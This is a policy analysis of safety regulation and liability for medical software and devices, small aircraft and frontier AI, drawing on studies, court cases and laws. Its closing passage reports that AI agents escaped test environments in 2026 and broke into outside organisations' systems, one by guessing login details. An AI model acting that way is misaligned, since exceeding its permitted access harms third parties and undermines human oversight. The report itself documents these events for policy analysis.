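Accounting for other features of the devices shrinks the threefold difference considerably. Ren and colleagues estimate that a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems has a 3.7 per cent chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9 per cent if it did not. The uncertainty ranges, roughly 1 to 13 per cent and 2 to 17 per cent, overlap almost completely. Whether the product included hardware mattered more. Companies recalled 12.1 per cent of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1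 per cent of software-only devices.

The two studies cover largely the same devices, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger. People have more chances to notice a fault in a widely used device, which may help explain why publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. A careful company may also recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale. The evidence supports asking for more clinical testing, but it does not show that the lack of a clinical study caused any particular recall.

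On 7 January 2026, the FDA withdrew its December 2017 guidance on clinical testing of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). Under the guidance, which was based on principles agreed with regulators abroad, software was expected to produce output linked to the patient's condition, process data correctly, and give results that were useful in the patients it was meant for. Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a more deregulatory approach to digital health, and McCarty's *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD* (2026) also calls it consistent with the recent relaxation.

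The guidance was never binding, and the FDA can still demand clinical data for a particular device. But a company deciding whether to pay for a study now knows less about what the agency will expect. If reviewers accept a comparison with an older product instead, the FDA's broad jurisdiction gives the company little reason to run one.

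## Hospital records and decision support: wide use with no settled safety regulator

Doctors and nurses in American hospitals order drugs, read test results and write notes in electronic health record systems, which the FDA mostly does not regulate as devices. These record systems usually include decision support, which is software that helps clinicians make choices, for example by warning that a patient is allergic to a drug. A missing warning can be fatal, but no agency has to approve the system that a hospital actually uses.

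| Date | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction settled | Only partly, in December 2016 | Congress removed many health records and some decision support from the FDA's device powers, and gave no other agency equivalent powers |
| Safety standard usable | Not yet for installed systems | Federal certification covers the vendor's product; a test of hospitals' own systems has existed since 2009 but is voluntary |
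| Liability settled | Never specifically | State injury law applies, but contracts often make hospitals cover the vendor's losses |
| Large-scale deployment | About 2011 to 2015 | Federal subsidies spread electronic records to nearly every hospital |

### Thirty billion dollars and a certificate

In 2009 Congress began subsidising electronic records. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that it eventually paid hospitals, clinics and doctors more than $30 billion to adopt them, and that over 95 per cent of hospitals did. To get the money, a hospital had to buy a certified product and use it for certain tasks, including decision support. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal office whose main job was to promote these systems, ran the certification. The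 FDA had a claim to regulate some of the software under its device powers but largely refrained from enforcing that claim.

Certifiers tested each product before hospitals installed it. Hospitals then decided which alerts to switch on, and the certifiers did not check the resulting setup. The certification programme also required vendors to test their products in real use, but Co and colleagues write that these evaluations were never effective.

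Some vendors allegedly cheated on the certification tests too. The Justice Department accused eClinicalWorks of programming its software to handle only the drug orders that it knew would be in the test. The company paid $155 million in 2017 without admitting wrongdoing. *Electronic Health Record Legal Settlements in the US* (Apathy, Howe and colleagues, 2022) found six vendors that had settled with the department for a total of $379.8 million. Four of them had allegedly misrepresented what their products could do to get them certified. A published test gives engineers a clear target, but engineers who know the exact test cases can pass without building what the test is supposed to measure.

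### Four criteria

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 excluded five categories of software from the legal definition of a device. One covers certified records that do the job of a paper chart. Another covers decision support that meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern from a sensor. A heart trace is a pattern, but a blood pressure reading from a routine appointment generally is not.
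2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a published treatment guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, so an app that advises patients directly does not qualify.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, instead of relying primarily on the software.

The government can still regulate an excluded function as a device if it finds the function reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It must first give notice and allow time for comment, according to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

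The boundary of FDA oversight has shifted since 2016, although the criteria are the same. In September 2022 the FDA read the third criterion narrowly, treating software as a device if it gave a single specific recommendation or a risk score for a particular disease. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery (2022) told clients that many products previously outside the FDA's oversight would now come under it.

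On 6 January 2026 the FDA relaxed both positions. It still holds that software giving a single recommendation fails the third criterion, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It also gave examples of risk scores it would not regulate. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a public briefing in March, explained how small changes could bring a product back under regulation.

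| The FDA will leave alone software that... | It will regulate software that... |
|---|---|
| predicts a patient's future risk of heart and circulation problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | predicts that risk for the next 24 hours |
| recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics | also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
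| drafts a report and suggests a diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | analyses the image itself |
| recommends conservative treatment or a surgeon for chronic back pain | does the same for back pain after a serious injury |

A company that relies on this policy is still selling something the FDA considers a device. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the agency can withdraw its discretion whenever it sees fit. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate" or explained exactly when a decision becomes time-critical. A developer whose software predicts heart attacks a week ahead therefore can't be sure whether the policy covers it.

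### Designing to stay outside

Developers can design software to meet the four criteria and so avoid FDA review. They can leave out the heart trace, even if including it would make the predictions more accurate, or predict next year's risk instead of tomorrow's. Neither choice necessarily makes the software safer.

Critics argued that the 2022 policy forced developers to "engineer artificial choice" into their products when guidelines clearly favoured one treatment, according to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026). Developers would then have had to show doctors a second, worse option only to keep the software outside the FDA's jurisdiction.

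The fourth criterion is more useful because it gives developers a reason to show how the software reached its recommendation. A program that recommends an antibiotic might display the patient's allergies, previous antibiotics and the guideline it applied. The doctor could then notice an outdated allergy record. In 2026 the FDA also advised developers to put the most relevant information first and avoid overloading the reader.

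But the criterion concerns what the software is intended to do, so a company does not have to run a trial showing that doctors catch bad recommendations. The FDA worries about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. It regulates software for urgent decisions because it considers this bias worse when people are in a hurry. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) criticizes the agency for supporting this concern with a single aerospace article from 2004. The criticism of the citation is fair, but a doctor with two minutes to decide has less time to check the reasons than one with two days.

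### How many dangerous drug orders do hospitals catch?

The best long-running evidence about installed systems comes from a test run by the Leapfrog Group, a non-profit organisation that rates hospitals. A hospital enters fictitious patients into its own system, and a clinician orders drugs that would harm them. Experts based almost all of these orders on real cases in which patients were injured or died. The score is the percentage of dangerous orders that trigger a warning or a block. The test also includes harmless orders, so a hospital can't do well by setting its system to warn about everything.

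*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analysed ten years of results from 2,314 hospitals.

| | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals tested | 157 | 1,812 |
| Average score | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks, such as allergies and drug interactions | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks, such as whether a drug is safe given the patient's diagnosis or laboratory results | 29.6% | 46.1% |

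After nine years, with most of the subsidies paid, the average system still missed about a third of the dangerous orders. It caught 98 per cent of those involving an allergy but only 33 per cent of those involving a drug unsafe for the patient's diagnosis. Hospitals volunteered for the test, so the national average was probably worse. Many more hospitals took part in 2018 than in 2009, so it is hard to say how much any one hospital improved. Co and colleagues report more recent average scores of around 75 per cent.

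The choice of vendor explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in hospitals' scores. To investigate the rest, Co and colleagues tested Medi-Span, a commercial drug database that generates alerts inside other companies' record systems. With every alert switched on, it scored 94 per cent. Hospitals using it averaged 61.1 per cent in 2017, 65.7 per cent in 2018 and 68.8 per cent in 2019. In 2018 their scores ranged from 24 to 100 per cent. Medi-Span as supplied caught every potentially fatal order, while hospitals using it caught 81 per cent on average.

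Two of the paper's five authors work for Medi-Span's owner, which benefits if people blame the hospitals. Hospitals also have good reason to switch off some alerts, because clinicians who see too many start to ignore them. But early results from 2024 support the same conclusion. In one group of 16 hospitals with the same record system and drug database, scores ranged from 26 to 89 per cent. A regulator approving the database would have assessed the version that scored 94 per cent.

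### Contracts that moved the bill

In 2009 the sociologist Ross Koppel and the software designer David Kreda described contracts that left vendors virtually "liability-free", according to Penn Medicine. Under a "hold harmless" clause, a hospital agrees that the vendor will not pay for harm, even when the software caused it. Vendors also relied on the learned intermediary doctrine, arguing that a trained clinician should notice the software's mistakes. Koppel and Kreda's examples included a program that confused kilograms with pounds when calculating doses and another that wrongly removed warnings about fatal allergies.

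Nobody knows how common these clauses were, because the contracts were confidential, as CAP Today's *Newsbytes* (2011) reported. One vendor quoted there defended them as normal in the computer industry. In 2016, ONC's *EHR Contracts Untangled* warned that many standard contracts required hospitals to cover patients' claims arising from software errors. Crowell & Moring's *Don't Sign That Yet!* (2016) reported that many hospitals had already signed contracts quickly to qualify for the subsidies.

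Under these clauses, an injured patient can still sue the vendor, but the vendor can make the hospital pay. That puts the vendor in the position of the toy example's exempt firm, which saves nothing by adding the backup sensor. A hospital that pays for accidents has a reason to demand safer software, but it can't rewrite the program. ONC's *EHR Contract Guide* (2016) recommended assigning each risk to the party with the most control over it. On that principle, the vendor would pay for the confusion between kilograms and pounds, and the hospital would pay if it had switched off a vital alert.

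Many contracts also barred hospitals from telling others about faults, even other customers using the same product. Some vendors restricted the publication of screenshots and treated the restrictions as confidential, according to *Assessing the Status Quo of EHR Accessibility, Usability, and Knowledge Dissemination*. A hospital choosing a system therefore couldn't easily learn about problems elsewhere, which weakened the pressure customers could put on vendors. The Cures Act required ONC to stop vendors of certified products from restricting such communication. ONC issued a rule to that effect in 2020, but the rule left the hold-harmless clauses in place.

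### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large maker of health records software, released a model that repeatedly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which the FDA had not reviewed.

Researchers often judge such a model by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan measured 0.63 at their own hospital. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18 per cent of all hospital stays. Studies elsewhere found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient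 Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

The model used antibiotic orders as an input, which was likely one of its weaknesses. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model was partly predicting what the doctor suspected.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on about 227,000 hospital visits in four health systems. For comparison, they set each alert threshold so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

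| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold, out of 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic reported figures of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, much closer to what outsiders found than its figures for the first version had been. The first version scored 0.65 to 0.84 in the same four systems, and the second did better in all of them.

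The model still raises many false alarms. Out of 1,000 patients at Michigan, about 41 would develop sepsis. The model would flag 25 of them and miss 16, and flag about 160 patients who did not develop it. The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the scores at that stage. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42 per cent of Michigan's cases. The alerts may also have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. The researchers did not test whether the model saved lives.

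The thresholds may matter most to a hospital installing the model. A score of 30 would be well above Michigan's threshold but below Emory's. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

Public criticism by outside researchers probably contributed to the redesign, and no regulator is known to have ordered it. In August 2025 Epic reported that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the improved version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

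The Cures Act does not fully explain the lack of regulation here. The FDA said in 2022 that AI sepsis-warning tools should be regulated as devices, according to a headline quoted in Discoveries in Health Policy's *FDA Releases Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022). *Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a post on the DocNotes blog, interprets the new guidance as keeping that position for software that detects sepsis from real-time data. Yet the FDA appears to have taken no public action over Epic's model. A regulator's jurisdiction makes little difference to engineers who don't expect the regulator to exercise it.

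### Is regulated software safer?

Nobody can answer this question by comparing accident counts. Device makers must report serious incidents, and the FDA publishes recalls. Record vendors have no such duty for the functions that Congress excluded, so a lack of recalls is not evidence that those functions are safe.

Record systems also do different work from AI radiology devices. A typical radiology device has one narrow task, such as finding a suspicious spot on a scan, and behaves much the same in every hospital. A record system has hundreds of functions, and its safety depends on thousands of local choices. Design controls like those the FDA introduced after the Therac-25 accidents might have caught the confusion between kilograms and pounds before release, but they would have done much less to prevent a hospital from later switching off the wrong alert.

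The evidence is not always better for regulated products. About half of regulated AI devices had no reported clinical study. Outsiders now know more about how well Epic's sepsis model works in ordinary use than about many of those devices, because several hospitals had the data and chose to publish.

### The case for leaving it alone

Supporters of the exclusion can argue that computerised drug ordering was safer than the paper system it replaced. Hospitals that made the switch had about half as many preventable drug injuries, according to *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, which pooled six studies on that question. If FDA review had delayed the change by several years, patients would have suffered injuries that even a mediocre system could have prevented. Most of the studies compared hospitals before and after the change, so other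 improvements may account for part of the difference, but the effect is large.

Hospitals adopted electronic records quickly because the government paid them to, so the speed of adoption does not show that it depended on the lack of a safety regulator. The government could have required a safety test as a condition of the same money. The Leapfrog test takes most hospitals two or three hours, so requiring it would hardly have delayed anyone.

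Supporters also argue that a clinician reviews the software's output before it affects the patient. This is a good argument for software that suggests a diagnosis and explains why, since a doctor can disagree with it. It is much weaker when a warning fails to appear, because the doctor has nothing to review. The drug-order tests measure this kind of failure. If the program misreads the patient's weight, the doctor may also have no way of seeing that the dose is wrong.

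Gonzalez and Newberger, lawyers who advise device companies, think the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they ask whether its latest relaxation puts innovation ahead of patient safety. They worry particularly about risk scores and likely diagnoses that nobody has properly validated.

Full premarket approval would be a poor fit for software that every hospital configures differently. Co and colleagues propose instead that every hospital take the Leapfrog test at least once a year and be required to report the result. They also propose that hospitals test new AI tools for ordering drugs in a similar way. Since 2022 the federal agency that runs Medicare has required hospitals to attest each year to reviewing a set of safety guides that includes the test. The agency could also require a score.

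## Medical devices and small aircraft whose legal rules changed

Congress excluded much hospital software from the FDA's powers everywhere at once, so nobody can observe how the same software would have turned out under regulation. Some medical devices allow a better test because the FDA relaxed its rules for certain types, such as ventilator tubing, and kept them for other types with similar risks. Comparing two kinds of hospital tubing isolates the effect of the law better than comparing nuclear plants with drones, which differ in many other ways.

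Economists estimate the effect of a rule change with a method called difference-in-differences. They measure the change in, say, yearly accidents among products whose rule changed, then subtract the change over the same years among similar products whose rule stayed the same. If yearly accidents fell from ten to six in the first group and from ten to nine in the second, they would estimate that the rule change prevented three accidents a year.

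A poor comparison group makes the result unreliable, so researchers check that both groups were following the same trend before the rule changed.

### Devices that left FDA review

The FDA sorts devices into three classes. A company usually needs premarket approval to sell a Class III device, the riskiest kind. A 510(k) comparison with an older product is normally enough for a Class II device, and for most Class I devices the company only has to register. In a survey of mostly young companies, FDA requirements cost an average of $75 million for a device with premarket approval and $24 million for one that went through the 510(k) process.

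*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares device types that the FDA moved down a class with similar types that it did not move. The paper revises Rogers (2023), which has the same title and mostly larger estimates.

Companies could hardly prepare for these moves. The FDA took about ten years to decide to move daily-wear soft contact lenses out of Class III because the safety evidence was in manufacturers' confidential applications. It chose which devices to move from Class II to Class I mainly by scoring past deaths and injuries against an undisclosed cutoff.

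| | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Daily-wear soft contact lenses | Ventilator tubing |
| Patent filings | At least 140% higher | 62% higher, but possibly by chance |
| Firms entering the market for the first time | 600% more, from about one per device type every ten years | 72% more |
| Serious adverse events | A rise that could be chance | A statistically significant fall |

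Surprisingly, devices became safer after the FDA stopped reviewing them. Rogers attributes this to liability. In the 1990s, courts generally treated the FDA's clearance of a Class II device as a defence against injury claims under state law. Moving a device to Class I removed both the review and the defence, so companies had to pay for harm for which they could previously have disclaimed liability.

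If that is right, the companies with the most to lose should have responded most, since Shavell's theory predicts little extra care from a firm too poor to pay damages. The largest third of companies did change more than smaller ones. Their chance of having at least one safety-related patent in a device type roughly doubled, and serious adverse events became rarer. But Rogers had asset figures only for publicly traded companies, so the comparison leaves out the small private firms for which bankruptcy matters most.

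In a later reform in 2015, the FDA moved more than 200 other device types from Class II to Class I. Most of them already had no special protection from lawsuits, so companies no longer faced the review but took on no new liability. Rogers found no significant change in serious adverse events or recalls. New firms entered after this reform too, which makes it less likely that competition explains the earlier improvement.

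The estimated size of that improvement is unreliable, however. Manufacturers' reports entered the FDA's public database in 1996, the year many of these devices changed class. Before it changed class, a typical device type had 0.17 reported hospitalisations a year, yet the 2023 paper estimates a fall of about two. Hospitalisations can't fall below zero, so most of the estimated fall must reflect a surge of reports about the comparison devices. Rogers also found a fall in reports from hospitals and other sources that the 1996 database change did not affect, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

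The legal explanation has a similar problem with dates. In June 1996, in *Medtronic v. Lohr*, the Supreme Court allowed injury claims over a pacemaker part that the FDA had cleared by comparison with an older product. After that ruling, devices that stayed in Class II also lost much of their protection from such claims, so moving a device to Class I in 1998 probably changed its manufacturer's liability less than Rogers's account requires.

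The evidence on moves from Class III to Class II is more limited because it covers only 12 device types. In the 2023 version, reported hospitalisations rose by about 2.4 a year per device type under the preferred comparison, an increase just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The increase in serious events disappeared when Rogers divided them by the number of medical procedures, but that was possible for only six types. These results do not prove that clinical trials for such devices are unnecessary.

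### Seven years in court

A new liability rule changes what companies expect to pay. A lawsuit may affect them differently, because they have to defend a product they have already sold.

In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024, published in an economics journal in 2026), Galasso and Luo, who also studied CT scanners, followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them faced mass litigation, in which one federal court handles the early stages of many similar claims together. The lawsuits concerned only 28 of the 2,089 product categories in which the companies operated, but they involved more than 215,000 claims.

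In years without litigation, a company had a 37 per cent chance of applying to the FDA to sell a new device in one of the affected categories. During litigation, which typically lasted about seven years, the chance fell by about 40 per cent, to roughly 22 per cent. Applications from other companies selling the same kind of device also fell, by about half as much. The defendants' work on other products did not decline.

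If a company redesigns a product while being sued over it, the patient's lawyer may present the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. Defence lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning during a case. The timing of applications fits this explanation. They recovered by around the second year after litigation ended, and the recovery did not begin earlier in long cases than in short ones. If engineers had only needed time to find a solution, applications should have started to recover before the longer cases ended.

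Companies filed more patents in the affected fields during litigation, and a larger share of those patents concerned safety. Liability therefore seems to have led engineers to work on safer designs, but also to have given managers a reason to delay selling them.

The devices that companies introduced during litigation had fewer reported deaths and injuries, and those introduced afterwards had fewer still. Deaths and injuries also made up a smaller share of all reported problems. Galasso and Luo acknowledge that they did not know how often doctors used each device. Doctors may also have avoided giving a controversial type of implant to their sickest patients, which would make the newer models look safer than they were.

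A failing product could also explain both the lawsuits and the pause in new applications. The result holds after adjustment for adverse events and recalls. But when Galasso and Luo compared only very similar devices made by the same company in the same year, the estimated effect halved and was only weakly significant, so the 40 per cent figure may be too high.

#### The reports that nobody could search

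The same study found that lawsuits depend heavily on what the public can see. The FDA normally puts reports of injuries and malfunctions in a searchable database, which lawyers use to find cases. Between 1999 and 2019, the agency let manufacturers of about 100 kinds of device send summaries to a separate database that it did not publish. It had been struggling to review thousands of reports a month with about 15 people.

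The unpublished database eventually contained 5.8 million reports. Galasso and Luo found that a company was more likely to be sued when the number of public reports rose, but additional hidden reports made no difference. A company can be fully liable under the law and still have little risk of being sued if nobody outside the company and the agency knows about the injuries. Here an administrative shortcut made lawsuits less likely without any change in liability law.

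### *Riegel v. Medtronic*

In 1996 a Medtronic balloon catheter with premarket approval burst while a doctor was using it to treat Charles Riegel's blocked artery. Riegel needed emergency surgery, and he and his wife sued, claiming that the design was defective.

The 1976 Amendments prevent states from imposing device safety requirements that differ from or add to federal ones. In February 2008 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that this blocked the Riegels' claims. The FDA had examined the evidence for this particular catheter and approved its design, so a jury that held Medtronic liable under state law would in effect be requiring a different design.

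Under the ruling, a patient can still sue if the company broke the FDA's requirements, for example by making the catheter differently from the approved design. Patients can also sue over most devices cleared through the 510(k) route, because the FDA has compared those devices with older products without setting specific safety requirements for them.

Lawsuits over devices with premarket approval became rarer after 2008. The chance that a company was in mass litigation over one fell by about 3 percentage points relative to high-risk 510(k) devices, a large change for something so uncommon. Galasso and Luo also found that the remaining lawsuits over approved devices no longer reduced applications for new products. They suggest that lawyers had switched from attacking designs to alleging manufacturing faults, which engineers can correct without redesigning the device.

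Galasso and Luo then used the ruling to estimate how much litigation itself discourages new products. The direction matches their main result, but the central estimate implies that litigation lowers the chance of an application by about 141 percentage points, which is impossible because a probability can't fall by more than 100. The estimate has a wide margin of error. It supports the conclusion that the effect is negative but is of almost no use for judging its size.

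The study did not test whether companies took less care over approved devices once they no longer faced the threat of design claims. Such a test would give the most direct evidence on whether a regulator's approval can replace liability.

Defenders of preemption argue that the FDA's experts weigh a device's benefits for all patients, while a jury sees only the patient the device injured. The strength of this argument depends on the quality of the FDA's review. Johnson (2026), in *Breakthrough or Breakaway Innovation?*, argues for loosening preemption for devices approved through the FDA's breakthrough programme, which gives promising devices faster access to the agency's staff and priority review. Johnson also wants closer supervision during and after the programme. If the agency accepts more uncertainty before a device goes on sale, it makes sense to leave the company with more of the risk.

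### The company that supplied the plastic

Companies can also become liable for products they neither designed nor sold. In the 1980s, DuPont and other large chemical companies sold materials to makers of medical implants and warned them that suppliers were not responsible for testing whether the implants were safe.

Then jaw implants made by Vitek began to fail. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in 1990, and many patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and could afford to pay. A leading maker of silicone breast implants also went bankrupt, and its patients sued the silicone suppliers. Implants were a small market for these companies, and a supplier could do little to improve a device that someone else had designed. Many suppliers took the simplest precaution and stopped selling to implant makers.

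Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, dated the change to the Vitek bankruptcy. They compared patents for implants, excluding jaw and breast implants, with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. In the 2019 draft, implant patenting fell by 36 per cent relative to the other devices and kept falling as more suppliers withdrew. The suppliers' own patenting in polymers did not measurably change, even at DuPont.

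Patients might have lost confidence in implants, which would also have discouraged research. To test this, Galasso and Luo compared American implant makers with foreign ones, which faced similar demand but could more easily buy materials from suppliers outside the United States. Patenting by American makers fell relative to patenting by foreign makers, which suggests that the loss of materials, rather than of customers, caused much of the decline.

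In 1998 Congress protected material suppliers from these lawsuits unless they took part in designing or making the implant. Implant patenting gradually recovered four or five years later. Galasso and Luo present the recovery only as an illustration, since other things also changed over those years. They put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but did not subtract any injuries those devices would have caused. Patent counts measure invention rather than safety, so a harmful device like Vitek's jaw implant can count too.

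Liability had a different effect when it fell on the doctors choosing the devices. In earlier work, Galasso and Luo found that device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' malpractice liability. They argue that a doctor who may have to pay for an injury wants safer equipment, which gives companies more reason to develop it. A doctor can choose a safer device and a manufacturer can redesign one, but DuPont's main choice was whether to sell the plastic at all. Galasso and Luo expect the same difficulty in AI and robotics, where small firms that might go bankrupt depend on large suppliers.

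### When an aircraft turns 18

American manufacturers delivered about 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna stopped making small piston-engined aircraft in 1986. Manufacturers blamed the decline on product liability, partly because people could sue them over aircraft that had been flying for decades. Recessions and a large supply of used aircraft probably also contributed.

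In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which bars most injury claims against an aircraft's manufacturer once the aircraft is 18 years old. The Act covers aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats that are not in scheduled passenger service. A new part starts its own 18-year period. People who were not on board can still sue, and so can anyone injured if the manufacturer concealed a danger from the FAA. Cessna resumed production after the Act passed.

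Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the 18-year limit to measure the effect of liability. An aircraft is almost the same machine at 19 years old as at 17, and the FAA's rules for it do not change, but its manufacturer is no longer liable for most accidents. They found that aircraft became less likely to have an accident after passing the limit, though age alone should, if anything, have made accidents more likely.

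Helland and Tabarrok's explanation is that owners and pilots became more careful. If an engine fails during a flight that the pilot should not have attempted, the manufacturer's insurer may still pay something to the family. Without that possible payment, the owner has more reason to spend money on maintenance and the pilot has more reason to stay on the ground in bad weather. Their evidence on pilots' and owners' behavior was consistent with this.

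This seems to contradict Rogers, who found that products became safer when manufacturers became more liable. But a pilot can check the engine and decide whether to fly, while a patient on a ventilator can't inspect the tubing. Liability improves safety most when it falls on whoever can best prevent the accident, and shifting it away from them can make them less careful.

The study does not show that liability is useless in aircraft design, because a manufacturer had made its main design decisions almost two decades before the exemption applied. By then, it had little left to neglect. Manufacturers are still liable for a new aircraft for 18 years, which gives their engineers good reason to design it carefully.

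### The first device of its kind

All these changes affected products that people already understood fairly well. Contact lenses and small aircraft had been in use for years, and the FDA and the FAA already had jurisdiction over them. None of the studies compares a technology released to the public before any regulator had jurisdiction over it with a similar one released afterwards.

In the 2025 version of Rogers's study, safety improved most after deregulation for mature device types. Engineers knew how these could fail and had written that knowledge into standards, so the FDA's review added less. Rogers concludes that relaxing review while people are still discovering a product's faults can increase risk even as it encourages innovation. The evidence that liability can replace premarket review therefore applies least to new technology.

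*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) comes closest to measuring what happens at first deployment. It compares the first high-risk heart device of each kind to seek premarket approval with those that followed. The first devices spent 34 per cent longer in the approval process, an extra 7.2 months, for a total of roughly 28 months instead of 21. Stern estimated that a delay of this length adds at least 7 per cent to the cost of bringing such a device to market.

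Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel a device's technology was, but fell considerably once the FDA published guidelines on what evidence it wanted. The FDA had jurisdiction over the first devices of a new kind from the start, but their engineers had to find out during the review which tests would satisfy it.

The guidelines may not fully explain the faster reviews. The FDA usually writes them after it has reviewed a few similar products, so its staff would probably have become faster anyway. Stern also measured time rather than safety, and reviewers may find a fault in a slow review that they would miss in a quick one.

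Small companies were less likely to be pioneers, as one would expect if the extra months were harder for them to bear. The delay also gives a company some reason to let a competitor go first. The FDA could shorten it by publishing its requirements earlier, without relaxing its standards for approval.

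## Frontier AI: which authority is settled and how developers work

Even the first heart device of its kind was submitted to an agency that could keep it off the market. By contrast, ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users by November 2023, before either the European Union or the United States had a statute on general-purpose AI models.

| Date | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction settled | August 2026, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, though lawyers dispute whether these cover unreleased models | Not yet nationally; California's law took effect in January 2026 and New York's follows in January 2027 |
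| Safety standard usable | Partly, since July 2025: a code of practice sets out a process, but developers choose their own risk limits | Not yet; state law makes large developers publish and follow their own rules |
| Liability settled | Partly, on 9 December 2026, the deadline for new product liability rules that cover software | Not yet; courts are applying ordinary injury law |
| Large-scale deployment | 2023 | 2023 |

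In both the United States and Europe, frontier AI was deployed before legal authority over it was settled, as happened with hospital records. But developers replace their models every few months, so a law that comes too late to influence one model can still influence the next.

### Who can demand evidence, and who can stop a release

| Measure | Who may demand evidence | Who may halt a release | Who pays for harm |
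|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office | The European Commission, on the EU market | Not covered; fines do not go to victims |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Courts, once someone sues | Nobody | The manufacturer, regardless of fault |
| California's SB 53 | State officials, who receive set reports | Nobody | Not covered; the state can seek penalties |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A new state office | Nobody | Not covered; the state can seek penalties |
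| US executive order of June 2026 | Nobody; companies may volunteer access | Nobody | Not covered |
| US "Super Intelligence Force", announced in October 2026 | Nobody, unless Congress grants the power | Nobody, unless Congress grants the power | Not covered |

The EU's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). Engineers can estimate this number before training with a common rule of thumb, multiplying the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of text fragments in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion fragments needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's threshold of 10²⁶.

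A developer can use the threshold to determine whether the rules apply, but not whether a model is safe. Developers of models above it must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Most large developers have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta has not signed it and that Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security.

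The AI Office still prefers informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If these fail, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph points out that the maximum for Alphabet would exceed €9 billion. The Commission can also accept a developer's promises and make them legally binding, which could turn a voluntary safeguard into an enforceable one.

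#### Models that nobody is selling

In the summer of 2026, several models got out of their test environments. An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had guessed login details it believed were part of the exercise.

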